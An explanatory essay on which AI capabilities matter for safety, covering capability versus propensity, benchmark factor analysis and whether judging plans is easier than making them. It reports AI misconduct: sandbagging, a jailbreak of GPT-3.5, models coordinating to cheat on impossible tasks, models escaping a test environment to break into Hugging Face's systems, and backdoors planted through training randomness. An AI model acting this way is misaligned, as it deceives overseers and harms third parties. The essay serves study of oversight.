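# Which AI capabilities matter for safety: planning, evaluating, self-correction and deception as distinct from general intelligence

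## Capacities, general intelligence and safety

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of this research concerns specific capacities, such as whether a system can write a plan, find flaws in a plan, correct its own mistakes, deceive people, or tell a test from real use. People often summarize these capacities as general intelligence or as an average score across many tests, but two systems with the same average can differ in the harm they make possible and the harm they help prevent.

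Imagine two systems that both average 70 out of 100. Planner scores 90 at writing plans and 50 at judging them, and Critic scores the reverse. A hospital asks each for a plan to move its patient records to new servers over a weekend. Planner produces a detailed schedule with staff rotas and a sensible order of work, but in hour six the schedule would have the old server wiped, which also holds the only backup. Planner approves the schedule when asked to check it. Critic writes a thin plan that stalls on Saturday morning because nobody has ordered the cables, but when given Planner's schedule to read, Critic finds the problem with the backup at once.

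The score of 70 does not show how Planner and Critic affect safety, separately or together. Planner is likely to cause accidents, because its plans are good enough for people to act on and nothing in the system catches the fatal step. It would also be poor at inspecting other systems' work. Critic mostly causes delay. Its weakness at planning gives some protection against misuse, because a criminal who starts from nothing cannot get a workable plan out of it, though one who already has a draft can get it corrected. Anyone who runs the two together has something stronger than either, for good or bad purposes, whether or not judging a plan is in general easier than making one.

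Most of the systems at issue are large language models, or software built around one. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a text by repeatedly adding a likely next fragment. Further training shapes these continuations into useful answers. When connected to the right tools, the model can also search the web, run code and operate a computer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. A chain of thought is the series of reasoning steps that a model writes out before it answers. These steps can make answers to hard problems more accurate and can also indicate how the model reached its answer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts.

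### "Intelligence" and "human-level"

"Intelligence" is an awkward word for discussing these risks. People disagree about what it means, so a discussion of danger easily turns into one about definitions. Many associate it with consciousness or feelings, which a system does not need to do damage. For others, it suggests ranking human beings, a practice with an ugly history. The standard also moves, since critics can dismiss each new achievement as not real intelligence. And the word brings to mind skill at mathematics more than skill at politics, although the ability to manipulate people may do more to make a system dangerous. "Capability" avoids most of these problems because it leads people to ask what a system can do and how well. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) also uses "capability", defining it as what a system can do under a stated testing procedure.

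The change of vocabulary has a drawback. A system that models language and people well enough to be useful may become good at deception without anyone intending it, as a chess program may learn to feint by learning to win. A list of separate capabilities obscures this possibility because it suggests that developers can choose which ones to build, and few would seem to have a reason to choose deception. Terms such as "cognitive ability" or "general problem-solving ability" make the possibility easier to see, because they suggest a common source from which many capabilities could arise together. People who prefer "capability" can accept this point, and some expect planning, manipulation and deception to improve together as models grow. How closely the capacities move together, and whether one statistical dimension, a general factor, accounts for most of the variation in models' scores, are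 empirical questions.

The term "human-level" has a different fault. People use it to mark the moment when AI becomes dangerous or transformative, but the thresholds that matter are more specific, such as whether a system can speed up AI research, escape its operators' control, or do a large share of paid work. Matching people at everything may be enough to cross some of these thresholds, but it is hardly ever necessary. The first chess programs to beat grandmasters very likely judged positions less well than their opponents and won by searching through far more moves. Go programs that could beat the best players later lost to much weaker players who knew of a particular blind spot. Bengio and colleagues described a similar unevenness in the general-purpose systems of early 2026, which could answer expert questions in science but still struggled to count the objects in a picture. Such a weakness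 is reassuring only if the harm in question requires the missing skill, so "human-level" becomes a worse guide as systems get closer to the thresholds.

The phrase "human-level" can also make AI look more powerful than it is. Grace (2022) observes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that the human level keeps rising because people keep acquiring AI tools. An AI artist that worked much faster than a person of 2015 might hardly outpace a person of late 2022 who had image software. Grace also argues that human power comes mainly from shared knowledge and coordination, and only slightly from individual brains. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. An AI system could therefore surpass one person without surpassing a society.

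This is a good argument against a sudden takeover by a single, slightly superhuman machine. It is weaker against a takeover by many machines, and Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. A case from 2026 supports her guess about coordination. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how OpenAI models in training, given tasks that were accidentally impossible, used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating.

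A more practical measure is how much a system helps people reach their own goals. One proposal compares what the same person can do with each of two systems. System X is at least as effective as system Y if the person can do everything with X that they could do with Y, in the same time or less. X is strictly more effective if they can also do at least one thing faster. To be effective in this sense, a system must be able to achieve goals and people must be able to direct it. A highly capable machine that pursued one fixed goal whatever its user asked would be nearly useless, but it could still be dangerous. One problem with the proposal is that its baseline shifts as other tools improve. An image classifier from 2012 gave its owner an advantage then but gives none now, because better ones are free.

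Safety testers apply a similar idea in uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without an AI system. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the laboratory work, though newer models might. The contrast shows why CSIS does not call every impressive skill a dangerous capability. A skill qualifies when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. These constraints vary with the user, since a well-equipped laboratory already has the materials and technique that a novice lacks.

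### Capability, propensity and elicitation

People need to know what an AI system tends to do as well as what it can do. A man who can cook a four-course dinner may still heat up soup on most evenings. Cooking the dinner is a capability, something he can do when he has what he needs and makes an effort. Heating up soup is a propensity, something he tends to do although he could do otherwise. A guest who had seen him only on ordinary evenings would wrongly conclude that he can't cook. To find out what he can do, the guest would have to give him a proper kitchen, good ingredients, a free evening and a reason to try. Testers do something similar with AI systems through elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or training to bring out what a system can do. The man might also burn a roast on purpose to avoid hosting Christmas. When an AI system deliberately performs below its ability on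 a test, this is called sandbagging.

*Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a working paper from early 2024, takes an example from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, usually refuses when a user asks for harmful text. After a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, it writes the text. The model is capable of writing harmful text but has a propensity not to, so a tester who took its refusals for inability would be wrong.

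Such mistakes matter because AI companies' safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds. Developers specify capabilities in advance, test whether a model has them and use the results to decide what to do next. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, lists proper elicitation among the requirements for a valid result. A success on a fair test is good evidence that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the tester wrote a poor prompt or left out a tool. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats assessing dangerous capabilities and assessing propensities to use them as separate tasks, and concludes that the tests available at the time could not rule out a given harmful capability.

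The two notions also need different mathematics. In item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring human tests, a common formula for the probability of success on a task is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply success rises with ability. When θ equals b the chance is one half, and from there it only goes up, so more capability never hurts. A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore multiply two such curves:

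P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. The curve rises to a single peak and then falls. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a system that wants the highest average should take the $30 gamble. A reckless system takes the $500 gamble and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10, even if both can calculate the averages.

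Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models from six families towards either end of four such scales, and found that capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone. The gain depends heavily on the task. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to 28 propensities and highlights one case in which the gain appeared. Measuring models' tendency to answer without the necessary information improved predictions of their success on benchmarks where half of the questions could not be answered from the accompanying passage.

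Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that must combine for AI systems to escape human control: capabilities that could undermine that control, a propensity to use them to do so, and a deployment that provides access and opportunity. They call a system misaligned if it has a propensity to use its capabilities against human intentions. CSIS points out that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, as when it obediently helps a malicious user, and that a misaligned model is not necessarily dangerous. In a July 2026 incident, models were both. By OpenAI's preliminary account, models in a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

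### Capacities that can harm and protect

CSIS reports that Hugging Face also used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events from the intrusion in hours instead of days. Most of the capacities that bear on safety can help both attackers and defenders. Researchers use "evaluation" both for judging a plan and for measuring an AI system. It is clearer to use "evaluation" only for judging a plan and to call the measurement of a system a "test".

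| Capacity | How it can enable harm | How it can protect |
|---|---|---|
| Making plans and carrying them out | Gives an attacker a workable sequence of steps, or lets a system get round obstacles without human help | Helps defenders to prepare for attacks and to repair weaknesses quickly |
| Evaluating plans | Picks the one workable attack out of many bad drafts | Catches a dangerous step before anyone acts on it |
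| Self-correction | Keeps a harmful task going after setbacks | Stops a mistake before it spreads |
| Deception | Gives users and supervisors false beliefs about what a system is doing | Helps testers to stage realistic frauds and to train people and software to detect them |
| Recognising tests | Lets a system behave well only while testers are watching | Helps a system to keep risky actions inside a practice environment |
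| Reasoning without visible steps | Leaves supervisors nothing to read | Gives quick answers when time is short, and keeps sensitive details out of written records |
| Judgement on questions that are hard to check | Makes bad advice persuasive where nobody can easily expose it | Improves decisions about research and policy where no answer key exists |

These capabilities differ in how their benefits compare with their risks. Reasoning without visible steps makes a system harder for supervisors to check and gives them little in return, while a good evaluator of plans is close to what Planner's hospital needed. The term "deception" needs care because Bengio and colleagues define it by its effect, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, which leaves open what goes on inside the system. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* warns against inferring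 an inner intent from such output without a convincing theory of how the system works.

The table is useful only if real systems can have some of these capacities without others, as in Planner and Critic, and if tests can distinguish them.

Early evidence from real systems is mixed. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight capabilities for each of several AI systems and finds that the systems differ in overall level but largely share the same strengths and weaknesses. Language and social cognition are among the strongest capabilities and action planning is among the weakest, so capabilities do differ within a system. But because the systems have similar profiles, a pair with strengths as different as Planner's and Critic's may be rare.

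*Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* warns that developers trying to test for honesty, which is a propensity, have often measured truthfulness instead, which is whether a model's statements are correct. A model that learns more facts will score higher on truthfulness even if it has become no more honest.

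## Is there one general ability behind AI test scores?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed a single underlying ability, general intelligence, to explain the pattern. Language models show the same pattern. A model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at coding and science questions too. To find out how closely models' scores follow a general factor, researchers use factor analysis, a family of statistical methods that describe many test scores with a few underlying dimensions.

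If the abilities to plan, judge plans and deceive all closely followed one general factor, a single number would describe much of a model's risks.

### How factor analysis works

The analysis starts from a table with one row per model and one column per test. Because tests use different scales, the analyst subtracts each column's average from its scores and divides by the column's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Every test then has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so k tests have a total variance of k.

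The next step is to calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise together along a straight line, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls along a straight line as the other rises. If Planner and Critic were the only models in the table, planning and judging would correlate at −1.

The analyst then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from model to model when the squares of the weights add up to 1. Its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation table, and dividing that by k gives its share of the total variance. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first.

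The share is easy to work out when every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r. All tests then get the same weight. Each row of the correlation table contains a single 1, for the test with itself, and k − 1 entries of r. The largest eigenvalue is the sum of a row, so

share of the first component = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If five tests all correlate with each other at r = 0.82, the first principal component explains 4.28/5, or about 86%, of the variance. With five uncorrelated tests it would explain 20%, and with a very large number of equally correlated tests its share approaches r. When all the correlations are equal, the share depends only on r and the number of tests, so a high share adds no separate evidence that a single ability exists.

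A share of 86% also allows for considerable differences between a model's scores on different tests. If two tests correlate at r = 0.82, one accounts for 0.82², or 67%, of the variance in the other. Among models with the same score on the first test, the standard deviation on the second is typically still 57% of what it is among all models.

Factor analysis in the strict sense differs slightly from principal components. It treats a model's scores as

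x = Lf + e

where x is the list of scores, f the underlying factors, L the loadings (how strongly each test reflects each factor) and e whatever is peculiar to each test, including error. Principal components leave out e. As Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains, quirks such as an awkward answer format then end up in the components. For the same reason, some researchers give a factor's share of common variance, which is only the part that tests have in common, and these figures are not directly comparable with shares of total variance. To decide how many factors to keep, many use parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data of the same size would usually produce.

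### A strong first factor

Several recent studies find a dominant first factor in language models' scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed ten widely used benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of a frontier-model leaderboard, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compiled scores for major releases from 2019 to 2025. Kearns used a much larger collection of openly available models.

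| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 configurations (a model at a given reasoning setting) | 12 | 79.4% of total variance |
| Krakauer | 19 with complete scores | 5 | 90% of total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 tasks from one benchmark | 72% of common variance |

For comparison, Krakauer gives 40% to 60% as typical for tests of people. Haznitrama and colleagues and Zhu both took their scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, so the studies are less independent than they look. Still, the first component is far too large to be due to chance. Its eigenvalue in Zhu's data was 9.53, and random data would rarely produce one above 1.79.

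Zhu also asked whether the four tests that imitate paid work, out of twelve, measure a separate ability. Under a rule fixed in advance, they did not form a separate factor. But when Zhu held out one of the four and predicted its scores from the other tests, a simple average explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%. The three factors did better with linear prediction methods but worse with methods based on decision trees. A single number therefore captures most of the differences between these models, but probably misses a little useful information.

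The correlations can also vary a lot within one study. Across eight of Krakauer's tests, they averaged 0.82 and ranged from 0.42 to 0.96. In a different set of six tests, the correlation was only 0.04 between HumanEval, which has short programming problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has difficult knowledge questions. That figure comes from very few models, so it is weak evidence that coding and knowledge are nearly independent. The comparison also leaves out the weakest models, which came out before MMLU-Pro existed and would have raised the correlation.

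### A possible second factor

Krakauer's scores come from developers' own reports and from third parties. One of these, the research organisation Epoch AI, collects benchmark results and supplied many of the scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A second component accounts for about 7% of the variance in these data and separates GPQA Diamond and competition mathematics from school arithmetic and short programming problems. Krakauer describes this as a contrast between reasoning and fluent execution, which fits the arrival of models that write out long chains of thought. But the component's eigenvalue is 0.35, well below the 1.48 that parallel analysis would require, so it could easily be noise. A second component looks much larger among models released after September 2024, but there are only four models in that group.

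Krakauer also removes the first component from the five tests and finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes such negative correlations as a sign that skills trade off against each other. But removing the component would produce almost the same average even if they did not. The five tests have nearly equal weights in the first component, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above average on one remainder has to be below average on others. If the remainders have equal spreads, their average correlation is −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

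The first component may be getting weaker. It accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specializing. Saturation, where most models score near the top of a test, could also have contributed, since the average score rose from 59% to 80% over the same period.

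Saturation lowers correlations because the remaining differences between models' scores are mostly noise. Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.8, and the first test's scores include random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, while the second test's scores have none. If models' true scores on the first test have a standard deviation of 10 points, the observed correlation is 0.78. If the models bunch together near the ceiling and that standard deviation shrinks to 1 point, the observed correlation drops to 0.36, even though the abilities still correlate at 0.8.

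Coding scores have bunched in a similar way. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares 34 models on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and finds a correlation of 0.72 between the two scores. However, the five best coding models were only 1.3 points apart on SWE-bench Verified and 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond. A weak correlation among the newest models may therefore be due as much to a test that no longer distinguishes them as to a real separation of skills.

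### Skills that rise together

Even a very strong general factor does not show that models have a general ability. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern, that scores correlate, from the psychological claim that a single capacity causes the correlations. A third variable can produce the pattern without any such capacity.

Suppose that learning to translate doesn't make a model better at chess, or the reverse, but that more training compute (the total computation used in training) improves both. The table shows twelve such models. Scores are listed in the same order for both skills, so the first translation score and the first chess score in a row belong to the same model.

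| Training compute | Translation scores | Chess scores | Correlation within the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25, 25, 35, 35 | 25, 35, 25, 35 | 0 |
| Medium | 45, 45, 55, 55 | 45, 55, 45, 55 | 0 |
| Large | 65, 65, 75, 75 | 65, 75, 65, 75 | 0 |

Among models with the same compute, the translation score does not help predict the chess score. But across all twelve models, the two scores have a correlation of 0.91, and the first principal component explains 96% of the variance. An analyst who did not know about compute might call this component general intelligence.

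The same thing happens with more skills. Suppose the standard deviation that compute produces in each skill is s times the standard deviation specific to that skill. Every pair of skills then has a correlation of s²/(s² + 1). When s is about 2.1, the correlation is 0.82, so five otherwise unrelated skills would produce the 86% factor calculated earlier.

A factor across models therefore does not show that one mechanism inside each model produces all of its skills, or that developers can't train those skills separately. In the example, a developer could give a large model a thousand extra hours of chess without changing how well it translates. The correlation is based on the models that developers have chosen to build, and most developers have tried to improve everything at once.

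In real data, size and time account for part of the general factor. Kearns found that a model's number of parameters, the values it learns in training, explained 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. After he removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. If all the correlations were equal, that drop would reduce the first component's share of the variance from about 66% to 51%.

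Kearns also built a model of the scores that includes size, in which the dominant factor split into three, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. He presents the dominant factor as largely a stand-in for size. But a version without size gave almost the same three shares once he rescaled the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship between ability and success. The split seems to result more from the rescaling than from size, which suggests that the number of factors depends partly on how the analyst treats the scores.

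Developers of frontier models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release dates instead, which explained about half of the variation in the first factor. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included no drop. After a similar adjustment, Krakauer found that the first component's share of total variance fell from 90% to 77%.

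A substantial factor remained in all three data sets. This is some evidence for a common source of ability beyond size or date, but models of the same size and age can still differ in training time and data quality, and either could raise many skills together. Zhu points out that newer models really are better, so adjusting for date also removes real progress.

Better evidence would come from changing one skill and seeing whether the others change. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, come closer to this with more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which was also Kearns's source. They used item response theory to split performance into a general factor and a part specific to each of six benchmarks. The general factor rose steadily with model size. The part specific to IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, hardly changed with size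 but was much higher in models tuned to follow instructions. These models also scored lower on the part specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, although this estimate was much less stable.

Contributors chose how to tune their models, so other differences may explain some of this. Even so, the same data showed both a strong general factor and a skill that seems to depend far more on tuning than on size. A developer might likewise make a model better at judging plans without making it much better at writing them.

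### What the tests measure

Calling the factor "general ability" assumes that the tests have construct validity, meaning that each measures what it is named after. Kearns describes two traditional checks. Tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If a mathematics test correlates as strongly with a history trivia test as with other mathematics tests, there is little reason to think it measures mathematics in particular.

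Some tests do well on these checks. Two of Kearns's tasks, which both involve recalling details from lists of objects, correlated at 0.93, while a sports task and a logic task correlated at 0.11. Zhu's paid-work tests did worse because they correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. Zhu also cites a review by Bean and colleagues (2025), which found that only 53.4% of 445 benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity.

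The general factor may therefore include things that few people would call intelligence. A model can do well because its training data contained the questions, or because its developers tuned it to handle the usual formats. Kearns notes that changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift a model's score considerably. Hardy and colleagues found that answers to some questions remained related even after controlling for the general factor and the benchmark each question came from, which suggests that the same habits of answering affect results on different tests.

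Models can also rank differently on an unfamiliar kind of test. Haznitrama and colleagues gave up to ten models a picture version of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out the missing figure in a grid. The scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the result only weakly suggests that the standard tests miss something. The models' combined score on three psychological tests, including text versions, had a correlation of 0.86 with the same average.

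For safety, the choice of tests matters more than the exact size of the factor. The tests in these studies mostly cover academic knowledge, mathematics, coding, following instructions and, in the newer sets, paid work. They seldom measure whether a model can deceive someone, correct its own mistakes or judge a plan. Long practical tasks reward a model that recovers from errors, but the final score doesn't separate this from everything else the task requires. "Web of lies", one of Kearns's nineteen tasks, is a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a model could deceive anyone.

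## Is judging a plan easier than making one?

Many people who work on AI safety believe that judging a piece of work is usually easier than producing it, often phrased as "verification is easier than generation". If so, a person can supervise an AI system that does the work better than the person could. For example, a hospital manager who could never have written Planner's schedule could still reject it after noticing that it wipes the only backup. If judging is not easier, supervisors need to be about as able as the systems they supervise, and supervision will fail as those systems become more able than their supervisors.

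Evaluators' judgements also shape the models, because developers train models partly by rewarding the outputs an evaluator prefers. A model may therefore learn to make mistakes that its evaluator can't detect.

Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, applied the claim to safety research in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. Leike wanted AI to produce most of this research while people concentrated on judging it. As the work got harder, people would judge it with the help of other AI systems, and their judgements would help train the next systems. He expected this to work for long enough to supervise a lot of alignment research, but not indefinitely.

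Most of his evidence comes from ordinary life. Spectators can see who is winning a football match without being able to play. Shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Employers spend far less time assessing their staff than the staff spend working. If the assessments were worthless, companies that skipped them should do better.

He also gives figures for peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. Much of that agreement could be chance. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, both accepting 1/16 of them and both rejecting 9/16. Committees can also agree on a wrong decision. Still, 12 hours of reading seems to give some information about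 1,000 hours of work.

Leike adds that human research depends on the same claim. If judging alignment research were as hard as doing it, someone who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to solve it again. This is a better reason to hope the claim is true than to believe it.

### Finding a route and checking one

The intuition has a precise form in complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

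Suppose a van has to leave a depot, visit 20 shops once each and return, driving no more than 300 km. Anyone can check a proposed route by adding up its 21 distances, but finding a route that short is harder. If direction doesn't matter, there are 20!/2 possible routes, or about 1.2 × 10^18, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need 39 years. With 25 shops, checking a route takes only five more additions, but trying every route would take about 250 million years. Cleverer methods handle 20 shops easily, but the worst-case time of every known exact method grows faster than any polynomial.

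The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that such examples prove less than people think. NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so P ≠ NP means only that checking a solution is easier than finding one among problems already selected for being easy to check.

Even for the van, the quick check can only confirm that a short enough route exists. If the dispatcher claims that no route under 300 km exists, there is no single route to add up, and nobody knows a quick way to check the claim in general. A commenter on Wentworth's post notes that many safety questions have this form. For example, someone who says that a plan has no fatal flaw is making a claim about everything that could go wrong, whereas someone who says that it has one can point to it.

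### A program that halts

Wentworth also gives a case in which judging is harder than making. Writing a program that halts (eventually stops) is trivial, since one that prints "hello" will do. But no program can decide, for every program it might be given, whether that program halts.

The standard proof starts by supposing that such a program, H, exists. Someone could then write a program D, which takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p would halt if given its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if p would halt and halting if p would run forever. So when D is given its own text, it halts if and only if it runs forever. This is impossible, so H can't exist.

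The mathematics is sound, but the generator only has to write one program of its choosing, while the evaluator has to be able to judge every possible program. Commenters on the post replied that a real supervisor doesn't have to do that. One of them compares it to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making a twelve-inch pile is easy and measuring a pile of 6.0000001 inches is hard, but whoever asked for the sand can say "make it taller". Similarly, a customer who wants a program that halts can send back anything confusing and ask for one without loops.

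The customer can also demand a proof. A computer can check each step of a formal proof that a program halts, even when finding the proof was difficult. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) formalizes the common belief that discovering true statements about programs is harder than checking statements someone else supplies.

Websites use this approach when they stop visitors from posting raw HTML, the code that web pages are written in. Harmless HTML is easy to write, but it is hard to be sure that a stranger's HTML is harmless, so many sites accept only a simpler formatting language. As a result, they also turn away harmless pages that the simpler language can't produce. Similarly, a supervisor who rejects every plan they can't follow will also reject some good plans that only a more capable system could have found.

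A better counterexample would be an object that is easy to make and hard to judge. One commenter suggests semiprimes, which are numbers with exactly two prime factors, such as 10,403 = 101 × 103. A computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits almost instantly, but there is no known quick way to confirm that the result is a semiprime if you see only the result. Leike gives a similar example, an encrypted picture of a dog. These objects are hard to judge because the generator has information that the evaluator lacks. If the generator shares the two primes, checking becomes quick, so asking a cooperative generator for an explanation helps a lot.

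Checking plans helps less when the planner is deceptive. Wentworth points out that an adversary would look for plans that fool both the supervisor and the supervisor's methods. A supervisor who sends back confusing plans would still have no reason to reject one that looks clear but has a hidden flaw.

The best reply is that one AI system could search another's work for flaws, so that people would only have to judge its findings. It is hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but usually much easier to confirm a correct claim that it has one at a particular line. The commenter who makes this argument had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and found that laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly once shown it. Leike reports that model-written critiques helped people find 50% more flaws in a task that was not especially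 hard for them.

Wentworth answers that people would rarely notice the cases where a flaw is hard to recognize even after it has been explained, so having seen few of them is weak evidence that they are rare. This objection is weaker for software than for most other work, because someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. A more serious problem is that flaws may remain when the critic stops finding them. If a plan has ten flaws and the critic has an independent 90% chance of finding each, there is a 65% chance that it misses at least one.

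### "Easier" and "easy enough"

Wentworth's disagreement is broader than the halting example. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he looks for the one belief that best explains why he and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, expect such different things from AI. He guesses that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, while Wentworth thinks they generally aren't.

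Wentworth offers the contents of his house as evidence. He believes that if he picked an object at random, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw that would have been worth paying to fix. Because buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to correct them. He and Christiano had already argued about portable air conditioners with a single hose. These machines blow indoor air out of the house, which draws warm air in from outside. A buyer standing in front of one feels the cold air and may never think about the warm air coming in elsewhere.

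Wentworth expects the same thing when people delegate alignment research to AI. They won't know what to pay attention to, so the work will have important flaws that nobody notices. Hiring an expert presents the same difficulty. A company with no security specialist can see whether a hired hacker gets into its network, but it may not know to ask whether other attacks would also have worked. Wentworth is nearly certain that Christiano is wrong, though he still thinks there is a significant chance that people will successfully hand most alignment work to AI.

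The household examples are evidence that judging is hard, but not that it is harder than making. Wentworth may have overlooked a fault in his refrigerator, but designing a better one would probably have taken him much longer than finding the fault. He is also only guessing at Christiano's view, and a person can believe judging is easier than making without believing it is easy.

Judging a plan can be easier than making one and still be too hard for the supervisor. Suppose a plan takes 1,000 hours to write and 100 hours to judge reliably, but the supervisor has only 12 hours. Judging can also be practical when it is harder than making. Writing a signature takes a second and comparing it with a genuine one may take an expert an hour, but a bank can spare the hour if the cheque is large. For supervision, whether judging is easy enough matters more than whether it is easier than making the plan.

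Comparing judging with making can also mislead because the result depends on how easy making has become. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that reliably checking software is now harder than writing it, which reverses the old intuition. Coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software with little help, can now produce complicated programs without much difficulty. This reversal could happen even if checking a given program took as long as before. For example, a company that can check only ten programs a day gains little from an agent that writes a thousand.

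How easy it needs to be to judge a plan depends on what happens when the judge misses a flaw. Wentworth argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. If missing one meant a death sentence, he thinks almost nobody would feel competent to review. The reply was that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegation only requires a meaningful chance of catching bad work. That standard is reasonable for mistakes people can recover from. If auditors have a 30% chance each year of catching a fraud, it has only a 17% chance of lasting five years. But a single irreversible act with the same 30% chance of detection succeeds 70% of the time.

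### What makes work easy to judge

Much of the disagreement comes from people thinking about different kinds of work. Judging seems easy to someone thinking of mathematical proofs, but not to someone thinking of air conditioners. The difficulty depends mostly on whether there is a clear standard, whether flaws are visible, whether the proposer is trying to mislead, and whether real-world results provide feedback.

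Without a clear standard, an evaluator doesn't know what to check. Wentworth says he could not write down a test for which refrigerator is best by his own long-term values. Even a mathematical proof would not help, because he could not tell whether its assumptions about his values were right. A commenter replied that this has little to do with complexity theory. If Wentworth had a formula for scoring refrigerators, a computer could score every model in the shop and pick the best, but he has no formula, and more computing power would not give him one. Software can have the same problem. Wentworth notes that stating exactly what a program should do, in a language a computer can check, often takes at least as much work as writing the program.

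Flaws can also stay hidden when the standard is clear. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the error, even though nobody was trying to fool them. Leike argues that so many nutritional supplements are bad because buyers can't easily check them. A buyer may know exactly how much of an ingredient a pill should contain, but needs expensive laboratory equipment to measure it.

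A proposer who wants to mislead can put a flaw where the evaluator is least likely to look, whereas an honest mistake may turn up anywhere. Leike describes how this could happen in alignment research. Training a model involves random choices, and someone who controls only the source of randomness can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a secret signal. A person who didn't know this could read a malicious system's training code carefully and find nothing wrong. Flaws can also get past an evaluator without any intent to mislead, because choosing the highest-scoring of many plans favours those the evaluator overrates.

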